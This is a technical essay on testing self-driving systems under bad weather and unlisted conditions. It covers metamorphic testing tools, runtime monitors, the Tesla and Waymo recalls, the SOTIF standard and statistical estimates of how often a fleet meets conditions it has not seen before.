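The evidence in the Tesla inquiry supports adding a second kind of sensor, because several conditions impaired the cameras and the warnings failed as well. But it doesn't show how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented. Measuring that would require testing the same cars with and without radar in fog, dust and glare.

### Braking for nothing

A car that treats every shadow or patch of haze as a danger makes the opposite mistake. In 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after some 300 reports of unexpected braking. Tesla released software updates early that year, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2026, having found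 little demonstrated risk. Reuters' *Les États-Unis clôturent l'enquête de 2022 portant sur 695 000 véhicules Tesla* (2026) reports that the cars had stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to threaten a collision.

On this evidence, missed hazards are the more serious of Tesla's two problems, though the counts aren't directly comparable because one is of owners' complaints and the other is of crashes. The counts also don't show that Tesla reduced false braking by accepting more missed hazards. NHTSA is asking what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected how often the system missed real hazards.

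False warnings are harmful even when they cause no crash, because drivers may learn to ignore all warnings. Suppose the cameras fail in 20 of every 10,000 hours of driving. A detector that catches 19 of those failures, but also gives a false warning in 1% of the other hours, produces about 100 false warnings, so only about one warning in six is real.

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. A quieter alert is less annoying when it is false but easier to miss when the cameras have failed. For each condition the car must report, such as glare, fog or a dirty lens, designers therefore have to specify how soon the warning must come, how noticeable it must be and how many false warnings are acceptable.

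## Testing whether the agent ignores what it should

The car's steering on the wet rural road is hard to check because nobody has written down the right steering angle for every image, and several angles may be safe for the same image. Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of telling whether a program's output is correct.

A metamorphic relation avoids the problem by stating how the outputs of two runs should be related. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still tell that a program is wrong if it gives different values for 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π. For a car, the tester alters an image, runs the policy on both versions and compares the steering. The inequality in the first section is a relation of this kind, as are Hu and colleagues' requirement that a classifier keep its answers and the test that deletes irrelevant road users. A relation can also require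 a change, such as a lower speed on a wet road, so it can test sensitivity as well as invariance.

### Rain and fog from Photoshop

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, an early tool for testing driving networks in this way. They tested three networks, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, that had placed well in a public contest run by the online school Udacity. Each network turns camera images into a steering angle. The researchers added fog and rain to the images with Photoshop filters, and also blurred, brightened, shifted and rotated them.

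Requiring exactly the same angle would flag harmless differences, so they tied the tolerance to each network's own accuracy:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the human label for the original image, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The factor λ sets how loose the test is.

If the MSE is 0.01 rad² and λ is 5, a network could be wrong by √0.05 ≈ 0.22 rad, or about 13 degrees, on every rainy image and still pass. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles that held its front wheels 13 degrees off straight would turn on a radius of about 12 metres and start to leave a 3.5-metre-wide lane within five metres.

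A strict test has the opposite fault and counts ordinary errors as violations. With λ = 1, the limit equals the network's typical error on clean images. If those errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about a third of the clean images would fail even without added rain. In the table below, the second and third columns continue this invented example, and the last two give the violations that Tian and colleagues counted across all three networks.

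| λ | Permitted error | Clean images that would fail | Violations in fog | Violations in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7° | 32% | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 2 | 8.1° | 16% | 6,503 | 2,650 |
| 5 | 12.8° | 2.5% | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 18.1° | 0.2% | 2,801 | 63 |

(For λ = 5, the paper's running text swaps the fog and rain counts. These figures follow its table.)

Rain violations fall by 99% and fog violations by 69% when λ rises from 1 to 10. Whether rain looks like a serious problem for these networks therefore depends largely on λ, which the tester chose.

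Tian and colleagues checked by hand the 6,339 violations reported at λ = 5, including those from the other alterations. They judged 130 of them, only 2%, to be false alarms, in which the steering was safe. But they did this for a single value of λ, so the study doesn't show how quickly false alarms increase as the limit tightens. They also couldn't find unsafe outputs that passed, because they checked only reported violations.

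A tolerance based on past errors allows the less accurate network larger errors. Rambo's MSE was 0.05 and Epoch's was 0.10. If these are in the paper's output units, where 1 is 25 degrees, λ = 5 allows Rambo an error of 12.5 degrees and Epoch 17.7. Lane width would be a better basis for the limit.

For simple alterations such as rotation, the researchers counted violations only if the alteration barely changed the network's average error. This filter removes cases like a 30-degree rotation, where the right steering angle may change. But it would also remove a change in brightness that made the network steer badly on every image, which is the kind of fault a tester most wants to find. They didn't apply the filter to rain and fog.

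### Comparing the two outputs directly

DeepTest's relation still needs a human label for each original image. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) dropped the label and compared the network's two outputs, counting a violation if they differed by more than a fixed bound. The two tests can disagree, as in these invented cases, where the label is 0°, DeepTest's limit is 12.8° and DeepRoad's bound is 10°.

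| Angle on the clean image | Angle on the foggy image | Test against the label | Test against the first output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 11° | Pass | Violation |
| −12° | 12° | Pass | Violation |
| 14° | 14° | Violation | Pass |

The direct comparison is the better test of what the network ignores. In the middle row, fog changes the angle of the wheels by 24 degrees, but the test against the label misses this. In the bottom row, fog changes nothing, yet the same test counts an error that the network had already made in clear weather.

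If the correct angle is the same for both images and the outputs differ by 20 degrees, at least one output is wrong by 10 degrees or more, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Zhang and colleagues used a generative network to add snow and rain to sunny recordings, then tested Chauffeur and two other networks from the Udacity contest, Autumn and Rwightman, on the altered recordings.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
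|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur both ranked above Rwightman in the contest, so a high rank was no sign of steady steering in simulated bad weather.

### Ten extra lidar points

Metamorphic relations can also test perception. In March 2018, software testers reported an error in Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo uses a detailed map to mark a region of interest, which covers the road and its junctions. According to Baidu's documentation, a filter removes lidar points outside this region before the software looks for obstacles. The testers derived a relation from that description. If O is the set of obstacles detected in a lidar frame, and O′ is the set detected after adding a few points outside the region, then

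O ⊆ O′

The extra points must not make any obstacle on the road disappear. The relation allows new obstacles to appear, so it is looser than invariance.

The testers scattered 10, 100 or 1,000 random points outside the region, using 1,000 recorded frames for each number. A frame normally held more than 100,000 points, so even 1,000 extra points increased the total by only about 1%. The number of detected obstacles fell in 2.7% of frames with 10 extra points, 12.1% with 100 and 33.5% with 1,000. In one frame, adding 10 points caused the system to miss a pedestrian. Such points might come from an insect or from sensor noise far from the road, neither of which is relevant to driving. Baidu's team confirmed the error and suggested data augmentation as a remedy.

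The true rates may be higher, because the testers compared the number of obstacles rather than matching them one by one. If the software lost a pedestrian and reported a false obstacle in the same frame, the numbers would match. On the other hand, the testers didn't run Apollo's tracker, which follows obstacles from frame to frame and might have compensated for a brief miss. The violations show a fault in detection, but we can't tell from them how often the car would have failed to brake.

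### When the relation is wrong

The lidar relation is trustworthy because it follows from Baidu's description of what the filter does. Testers usually derive driving relations from general ideas about good driving, which may not hold in every scene. Tian and colleagues write that their techniques should readily apply to braking and acceleration. Their software might, but the relation they test would not hold there because a car should slow down in fog.

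Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, use separate relations for speed and steering. They apply 11 relations from earlier research to Interfuser, a driving system with cameras and lidar, in the Carla simulator. Some relations require a lower speed, for instance when day changes to night or sun to rain. Others require steering to stay the same while the car is avoiding an obstacle, for instance when the obstacle becomes larger or smaller.

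That last relation holds only in some scenes. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, with 0.85 metres free on each side. If a crate sticks 0.4 metres into the lane, the gap is 0.45 metres and the car can drive straight on. If the crate sticks out twice as far, the gap shrinks to 0.05 metres and the car should steer away or stop. But the steering should stay the same if the crate only becomes taller, or if the car is braking to a stop behind it anyway. As worded, the relation applies whenever the car is trying to avoid an obstacle, regardless of how the obstacle grows or how the car avoids it.

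Another relation requires the car to steer the same way when its position changes. The researchers say a tester can change the position by starting the car in a different lane. But a car that has to swerve around an obstacle in the right-hand lane has no reason to swerve if it starts in the left-hand lane.

The rule about night is too strict in some cases. The car in the parked-van example needed only about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road. Lidar doesn't need daylight, so a car that has it can probably keep its speed on a lit street at night and still stop in time, but it would violate the rule by doing so. The rule makes more sense for a car with only cameras on an unlit road at 90 km/h, where the stopping distance is almost 60 metres.

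Yousefizadeh and colleagues reduce the harm from such relations by comparing two versions of the driving system and searching for scenes in which one violates a relation more than the other. If a relation is wrong for a scene, both versions may violate it equally, so the difference is zero. But if an update makes the car steer further around larger crates, the method would record a larger violation for the new version and count the improvement as a decline.

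The simulator can give different results for the same test, so the researchers ran any test with a notable violation twice more and used the median of the three results.

### Relations written by language models

Writing relations by hand is slow, and people tend to reuse the same few. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to derive them from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. Three models convert each rule into a fixed form that states the type of road, the change the tester makes and how the car should respond. For example, given an intersection, when the tester adds a red light, then the car should slow down. GPT-4o then checks the candidates with three yes-or-no questions, and the software keeps the one with the best score.

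Three experts judged whether the relations matched the traffic rules, and they agreed or strongly agreed in 93.3% of cases for Germany and 94.4% for California. They objected to one relation that requires a car to slow down when the tester adds a 50 km/h sign, because this is wrong for a car already driving at 40. They also objected to one that requires a car to keep its current speed when the tester adds a green light, because this is wrong for a car that is standing still. Neither relation specifies the speeds at which it applies. AutoMT tries to address this by matching each relation to recordings in which the car has a suitable speed.

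Image-editing software then adds the object or the weather, and a video generator turns the result into a short clip. Automatic checks accepted only 41% of the German tests and 48% of the Californian ones. They rejected the rest mostly because the requested change didn't show up in the image. With nine relations that people had written, the acceptance rates were 50% for the German tests and 39% for the Californian ones.

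Liang and colleagues ran the tests on six networks that output both steering and speed. Violation rates ranged from 9% to 28% for AutoMT's relations and from 5% to 16% for the human ones. A higher rate could mean that AutoMT found more faults or that more of its relations were wrong. To find out which, they showed 15 licensed drivers 118 pairs of original and altered clips and asked whether the network's response was reasonable.

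| | Drivers saw a problem | Drivers saw no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

Drivers found about a third of the violations acceptable. The paper's false-positive rate is lower, at 14.8%, because it is a share of all the cases. The relations also missed 39% of the problems that drivers saw. In one such case, the car slowed down for an added red light, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop.

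Drivers are not a perfect oracle either. Agreement among their answers was only fair, with a kappa of 0.25, where 1 is complete agreement. In one case, drivers found it acceptable that a network kept its speed after the software added snow. Liang and colleagues maintain that a car should in principle slow down in snow, and the braking formula implies the same unless the car was already slow enough to stop in time.

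*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (Zhang, Towey and colleagues, 2025) examined relations that ChatGPT wrote for automated parking without a set of traffic rules to work from. Experts scored each relation out of five on seven criteria. The average total rose from 22.2 out of 35 for GPT-3.5 to 24.0 for GPT-4, mostly because clarity rose from 2.8 to 4.0. Correctness rose only from 3.2 to 3.4. Both models got full marks for computational feasibility, so a relation could get a fairly high total even if it was incorrect.

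Under one of GPT-4's relations, a vehicle parking in rain or snow should adjust its approach for safety and end up in the same position as in clear weather. This sensibly lets the manoeuvre change while the result stays fixed, but "adjust for safety" doesn't specify anything a tester can measure. The experts gave the relation three points out of five for correctness. Zhang and colleagues then revised their criteria so that an incorrect relation scores zero on everything and vague words such as "may" and "could" lose marks.

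Newer models outperform the ones used in both studies and may write better relations. A tester would still have to check each relation for a missing range or condition, as in the speed sign and green light examples.

### When more than the weather changes

A correct relation can still give a misleading result if the altered image is unrealistic. DeepRoad (Zhang and colleagues) objects that DeepTest's fog looks like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and that its rain looks like lines drawn over the picture, without the blur of a wet camera. A tester who finds a violation in such an image can't tell whether the network or the image caused it.

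Unrealistic fog can also hide faults. In the earlier fog example, a vehicle 20 metres away kept 55% of its contrast and one 92 metres away kept only about 6%. An even layer of grey that left 55% of the contrast everywhere would give the distant vehicle about nine times the contrast it should have. A network could pass that test and then miss the distant vehicle in real fog.

DeepRoad's images look more convincing. Its software learns to encode sunny and snowy images in a shared form, so it can add snow by encoding a sunny image and generating a snowy version from the result. It doesn't need photographs of the same road in both conditions. However, it learned snow from 1,000 frames of a single YouTube video and rain from another, so it may copy other features of those videos along with the weather. One of the generated snow scenes has a darker sky, and a network that steers differently there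 may be responding to the light. The researchers also removed frames with moving wipers from the rain video, although a camera behind a windscreen would have to cope with them.

The generator may also explain Autumn's odd result in the rain. Autumn has the same 5,279 violations at every bound, so each of those images changed its steering by more than 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier images. But Autumn also calculates optical flow, the apparent motion between images. If the generator produces each frame separately and the texture flickers, Autumn would detect motion that isn't there, and the violations would be partly due to the generator.

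A tester could have the software encode a sunny image and generate a sunny copy of it. Any difference in steering between the original and the copy must come from the software. If the rainy copy changes the steering by 12 degrees and the sunny copy changes it by 10, the test has shown little about the effect of rain.

Edits that add a single object have the same problem. AutoMT's editor removed trees when it added pedestrians to one scene. Liang and colleagues regard the trees as non-critical, but a network that uses a row of trees to find the edge of the road might steer differently without them. Simulators can also change too much or too little. In a test of drone software, engineers rotated the objects in the simulated world and expected the drone to fly as before. They forgot to rotate the sun, so in some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad and the drone had trouble landing.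 The test revealed that the drone's vision was sensitive to shadows, rather than revealing a sensitivity to direction.

Retraining a network on altered images doesn't show whether those images are realistic. After Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on some of their synthetic images, its mean squared error on other images with the same Photoshop effects fell from 0.18 to 0.10 for fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 for rain. They would have needed recordings from foggy roads to find out whether Epoch had also improved in real fog.

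### Checking relations on the road

A monitor can also check metamorphic relations while the car is driving, as MarMot does. Human labels are not available on the road, so such a monitor has to compare the network's outputs with each other. It can use only input changes that software can make in a few milliseconds.

One possibility is to mirror the image, which should reverse the steering:

π(mirrored image) = −π(original image)

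Suppose the network steers 2 degrees to the right on the original image. It should then steer 2 degrees to the left on the mirrored image, but it steers 5 degrees to the right. This is a 7-degree discrepancy, so at least one of the two outputs must be wrong by 3.5 degrees or more. The monitor can slow the car or warn the driver without knowing which output is wrong.

The car may still be in danger even if the outputs agree. A drop of water that hides a stopped vehicle also hides it in the mirrored image, and the network will steer straight ahead in both. The mirroring test is also imperfect because a mirrored German road shows traffic driving on the left. A network that has learned to keep right may respond differently to it without this being an error.

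Each relation also requires another run of the network. The policy with CLIP features in Mallak and Maalouf's study took about 67 milliseconds per image, so if the second run has to wait for the first, a car at 25 m/s travels another 1.7 metres before the check finishes. False alarms are a larger problem. At 30 images per second, a sound network that breaks the relation once in 1,000 images would set off 108 alarms an hour. The monitor could wait for ten violations in a row, but that takes a third of a second, in which the car travels about 8 metres.

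## Missing factors and wrong entries

Testers can only compare the car's behavior with the responses specified for the listed factors, so a specification can be wrong in two ways even if the car passes every test. A missing factor is one that nobody listed, such as the stubble smoke in the earlier example. A wrong entry gives a listed factor the wrong response, such as keeping the speed recorded on a dry road after snow is painted into the scene.

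Engineers have to discover a missing factor before they can address it, and rechecking the existing entries won't reveal it. When an entry is wrong, they already know the factor and have to change the response, the range or the output. More examples don't help if they all have the same wrong answer.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's robotaxis stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, but in some circumstances they drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. The cars had recognised the buses, so adding "school bus" to a list of factors would not have fixed the problem.

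An accident alone is often not enough to identify the fault that caused it. Waymo also recalled its cars for driving at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first fault calls for a different rule and the second for better detection.

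### The Waymo flood recall

On 20 April 2026, San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. That day an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Floodwater swept it into Salado Creek. Clayton's (2026) *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* reports that another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater about two weeks earlier. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

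Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars "may slow but not stop" on faster roads when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. The recall for this defect covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system.

Waymo introduced an interim remedy on the day of the accident, and its Safety Board decided on the recall four days later. The interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how a car responds to water it has already reached. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it submitted the report on 6 May. Five days later, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to describe that remedy in an amended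 report.

The interim remedy did not prevent another incident on 20 May, when an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. More than two inches of rain had fallen during the afternoon rush hour, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Waymo plans for floods by monitoring National Weather Service alerts, which are only a proxy for water on the road. The car reached the water before the service had issued any alert about possible flash flooding, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). By the next day Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston as well as San Antonio, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

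Passengers in San Antonio could ride with Waymo again in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) describes alerts that react faster to heavy rain and software that is better at detecting floodwater and adjusts the route. Waymo opened the service to all riders there in October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Neither outlet identifies the new software as the final remedy for the recall.

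Flooding stopped the cars again on 18 November, this time in San Francisco. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that one car blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled on a flooded stretch of road. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. If they could have driven through but didn't, they made the opposite mistake from the car in San Antonio, though a car that stops in traffic is usually less dangerous than one carried off by floodwater.

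In April the car detected the water on the road and reacted, so water was not a missing factor. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* also mentions earlier floods in Phoenix in which Waymo cars got stuck with passengers on board. The car's response in April was wrong, but the public documents don't establish why, and Waymo left the field for the cause blank in its recall report. Its engineers may have specified slowing for all standing water, which would be a wrong entry in the specification. Or they may have specified stopping for deep water, in which case the entry was right and the software misjudged the depth or failed to carry out the stop.

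### Depth and speed together

Slowing down is a sensible response to shallow water. To see where it stops being enough, take a car of 2,000 kg whose underside covers 8 m² and sits 20 cm above the road. If the water is 35 cm deep, the body displaces 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 m³. That water weighs 1,200 kg, so it carries 60% of the car's weight and leaves the tyres with 40% of their usual grip. At 45 cm the car floats, whatever speed it arrived at. (This treats the car as a watertight box and ignores the wheels. A current can push the car off the road well before it floats.)

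The faster the car is travelling, the farther from the water it has to decide whether to stop. With a friction coefficient of 0.4 and half a second before the brakes act, it needs about 15 metres to stop from 20 mph and about 50 metres from 40 mph. A camera 1.5 metres above the road views water 50 metres ahead at an angle of less than two degrees. At that angle, the surface mostly reflects the sky and hides the road beneath, so the car has less information about the water's depth when it has to decide at 40 mph than at 20 mph.

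| Water on the road | Street at 20 mph | Road at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Thin film | Keep speed | Slow down, because braking takes longer |
| 10 cm | Cross at walking pace | Cross at walking pace, but brake earlier |
| 45 cm | Stop; decide at least 15 m away | Stop; decide at least 50 m away |

These responses are illustrative. The entry "standing water: slow down" is harmless in the first two rows but fails in the last, at either speed. Entries for depth and road speed also can't be written separately, because how far ahead the car must measure the depth depends on the speed.

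The car will usually be unsure of the depth, so a designer also has to specify how much doubt justifies a stop. If driving into deep water is 500 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds about 0.2%. On a fast road, a sudden stop could cause a collision from behind. If that risk makes a needless stop ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 2%. This reasoning could lead a designer to make the car stop less readily on fast roads, though nothing in the recall report indicates that Waymo reasoned this way. With a very low threshold, the car would stop for many harmless puddles and block traffic.

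### Known and unknown hazards

The car in San Antonio could have behaved as it did without a broken part. Older safety standards for vehicle electronics deal mainly with faults such as a failed chip or a loose connection. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022; ISO 21448, or SOTIF) covers harm from systems that work as built but are inadequate for the situation. It distinguishes insufficiencies of specification, where the makers specified the wrong behaviour or left something out, from performance insufficiencies, where the system falls short of what they specified. A missing factor and a wrong entry are both insufficiencies of specification. Software meant to stop the car for deep water would have a performance insufficiency if it misjudged the depth.

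SOTIF also sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the rural road, the four classes might contain these examples:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Deep water across a fast road | Light rain on a straight road, for steering |
| Unknown | Smoke that nobody listed | Pollen that nobody listed |

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of research on generating test scenarios, describes the standard's goal as making the class of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible. Developers do this by finding triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off the hazardous behaviour. Each discovery moves a scenario into the known class. Developers can then change the system, exclude the condition or accept the remaining risk.

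A wrong entry is hard to place in this scheme. Before an accident, engineers might have filed "standing water on a fast road" under known and not hazardous, because the car slowed down for it. They knew about the scenario but not its danger. A team that looks for hazards only outside its list would miss it, so the team also has to test the entries it believes to be safe, including under the most extreme conditions they cover.

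Before release, developers have to show with sufficient confidence that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this risk but gives no figures for how many hazardous scenarios may remain or how often they may occur. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that developers may have to reconsider the risk after release if new triggering conditions emerge, or if assumptions about the environment or traffic rules change.

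### Looking for factors nobody named

Errors that the listed conditions can't explain may mean that a factor is missing. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses a statistical test to detect this. When more scenes deviate significantly from the model than chance would produce, the method adds a new condition to the model, on the assumption that some triggering condition is responsible. For example, a test at the 5% level would flag about 50 of 1,000 ordinary scenes by chance. If it flags 120, something is probably missing from the list. An engineer still has to look at the flagged scenes and work out what they have in common.

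In *Robustness and Adaptation to Hidden Factors of Variation*, Paul and Burlina (2022) used a generative network to propose the factors instead. They trained it on photographs of 43 classes of German traffic signs and gave it ten adjustable settings. They did not specify what each setting should change, but the training rewarded images from which another network could recover the settings, so each one had to produce a visible change.

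Paul and Burlina then tested a sign classifier on generated images. For each setting, they divided its range into ten intervals, measured the classifier's accuracy in each and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. A large gap means the classifier is sensitive to whatever the setting controls. The three most influential settings had gaps of 22.9, 18.5 and 13.5 percentage points, and no other setting had a gap above 1.4 points. They judged from the images that the first setting controlled the size of the sign and the other two controlled the lighting.

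They tried three kinds of retraining to remove the sensitivity. The table shows results on generated images for the setting that resembles sign size.

| Training | Accuracy gap | Lowest accuracy in any interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 22.9 points | 65.8% |
| Extra generated images across the whole range | 4.1 points | 94.3% |
| Penalty if the setting can be read from the classifier's features | 10.8 points | 86.1% |
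| Penalty if the answer changes with the setting | 34.9 points | 48.5% |

The extra images look very effective here, but they came from the same network as the test images. The evidence is weaker on real photographs, which Paul and Burlina grouped by measured sign size and brightness. Two of the three methods reduced the gap for sign size, but none reduced it for lighting. The penalty, which was supposed to make the answers more stable, made them much less stable for the setting in the last row.

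The method can reveal a factor that nobody named, but only if that factor already varies in the photographs. For example, a network trained on photographs of dry roads would not generate a flooded one. Paul and Burlina add that their settings change the whole image, while many factors in a driving scene affect a single vehicle or person. A setting for overall brightness is therefore easier to discover than one for a vehicle's flashing lights.

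Finding that a system is sensitive to a factor doesn't show that the system should ignore it. A classifier should ignore how large a stop sign appears in the image, but a car can use that size to judge how far away the sign is. Software that discovered this factor and automatically trained the whole car to ignore it would replace a missing factor with a wrong entry.

### An ambulance that looks like a large car

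*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to look for missing factors using human feedback. Suppose a car learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the system represents an ambulance with its siren on the same way as any other large vehicle, so the car keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the same simulator can't correct this, because the system has no feature that distinguishes the two.

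Many real situations s_real can thus correspond to one simulated situation s_sim. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call s_sim a blind spot if the learned action π(s_sim) is unacceptable in at least one of them:

B(s_sim) = 1 if A(s_real, π(s_sim)) = 1 for some s_real that looks like s_sim

A is a person's verdict on an action, 1 if the action is unacceptable and 0 if it is acceptable. One unacceptable verdict proves a blind spot, but acceptable verdicts cannot rule one out, however many there are. For example, if one large vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance on call, a supervisor who watches 1,000 encounters with large vehicles has a 37% chance of never seeing such an ambulance.

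*Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”* (Matheson, 2019) gives the example of a car that acts correctly in nine out of ten such encounters. A majority vote over the verdicts would label these encounters safe and hide the errors. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use an algorithm that estimates how reliable the verdicts are. A classifier then predicts which unreviewed situations are also likely to be blind spots. When the agent reaches one, it asks a person what to do.

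They tested this in two simple video games with a simulated expert in place of a person. In one, a bird has to fly low near copper pipes and high near steel pipes, but the agent can't tell the metals apart. The table gives the results for an expert that objects only to the more serious mistakes.

| Source of the blind-spot model | Reward | Steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| None; never asks | −316 | 0% |
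| Demonstrations, with differences reviewed | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations only | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections while the agent acts | −125 | 14% |
| None; always asks | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent recovered 58% of the reward lost by never asking, while asking on only 14% of steps. With the reviewed demonstrations, it did worse than an agent that never asked. The expert flew low from the start, so the recordings contained few of the dangerous positions the agent would get into, and the reviewer accepted the early differences as harmless. The same could happen with driving data, because an experienced driver turns back well before a flooded underpass, which leaves no recording of how to brake at the water's edge.

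Corrections can reveal wrong entries too. A safety driver who stops the car in front of deep water has found a fault, whether or not water was on the list. But driverless taxis have no safety driver, so companies have to collect most corrections before they remove the driver. The method also assumes that blind spots are related to features the agent can already detect, such as a vehicle's size or colour. If ambulances share these features with delivery vans, the car would have to ask for help beside every van.

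### Estimating what is missing

A company can't list the conditions it has yet to meet, but it can estimate how often it will meet a new one. It uses the Good–Turing rule, which statisticians developed to estimate the chance that the next observation belongs to a category not yet seen. If n is the number of drives so far and f₁ is the number of kinds of condition that occurred exactly once, then

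P(the next drive brings a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose engineers sort 10,000 drives by the kind of condition each one met, and 12 kinds occur exactly once. The estimate is 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%.

Removing one drive from the collection shows why the rule makes sense. That drive's kind is new only if none of the other 9,999 drives share it. This is true of 12 of the 10,000 drives, or 0.12%. The count of 12 is subject to chance, and a rough 95% interval for the percentage runs from 0.06% to 0.21%.

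A 0.12% chance is small for one car but not for a fleet. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provides over half a million trips a week (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). At that volume, the invented rate would give about 600 trips a week with a kind of condition absent from the original 10,000 drives. Most of these conditions would probably be harmless, but the rule estimates only how often new conditions occur, not how dangerous they are.

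*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to conditions that have occurred fewer than τ times, because a system may need several examples of a condition before it handles that condition reliably. It also proposes weighting each condition by the harm it could cause, but a company would then have to estimate the harm of conditions it has never met.

Pal and colleagues' data show how much the result depends on the definition of a kind. In recordings from motion sensors worn by two people, they counted 14 kinds of situation when they distinguished only the activity, 44 when they added the sensor's tilt, and 78 when they also added the intensity of movement. Finer definitions leave fewer examples of each kind, so the estimated share of poorly covered situations rises. If a car's engineers treated every drive as its own kind, f₁ would equal n and the estimate would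 be 100%, while a single kind called "driving" would give an estimate of zero. The engineers therefore have to define the kinds before they count, ideally so that two drives of the same kind require the same response.

Their figures use each situation's share of the sample as its true probability, so any situation absent from the sample gets a probability of zero. The Good–Turing rule is meant to avoid this, so the figures don't test the rule itself.

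The rule also requires the people or software sorting the drives to recognise a new kind when it appears. If the software records an ambulance as a large car, it adds to the count of an old kind, and the estimate falls even though the system has just met something it can't handle.

Finally, the drives must be independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the next one. Weather makes drives dependent because one storm can affect many of them. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 drives crossed the same flooded underpass on the same afternoon. Flooding then has a count of 40 and adds nothing to f₁, although the company has experienced only one flood. It would be better to count the days on which each kind appeared. If the drives took place over 100 days and 12 kinds appeared on only one day each, the company should expect about 0.12 new kinds a day, or one every eight days.

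The assumption about the mix fails in a new city. Suppose all 10,000 drives took place in a city where streets never flooded, and the company then moves to one where one drive in 200 meets a flash flood. The chance of a new kind there is at least 0.5%, more than four times the estimate, and the company could not have calculated this from the old drives. Pal and colleagues consider it an advantage that a company can compute their measure before deployment, but this holds only if the data come from the place of deployment. The company would have to start a new count in each city, and perhaps in each season.

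### Comparing the remedies

Companies have four main ways to deal with an incomplete or incorrect list.

| Remedy | Against a missing factor | Against a wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operating domain | Works if the excluded conditions happen to include it | Works once someone knows what to exclude |
| Monitor for novelty | Works if the sensors can register the difference | Rarely works, because the condition is familiar |
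| Patch after each event | Adds the factor after the first failure | Works if engineers find the real cause |
| Train on broader data without a list | Works if the data contain it with the right response | Repeats the error if the data contain it |

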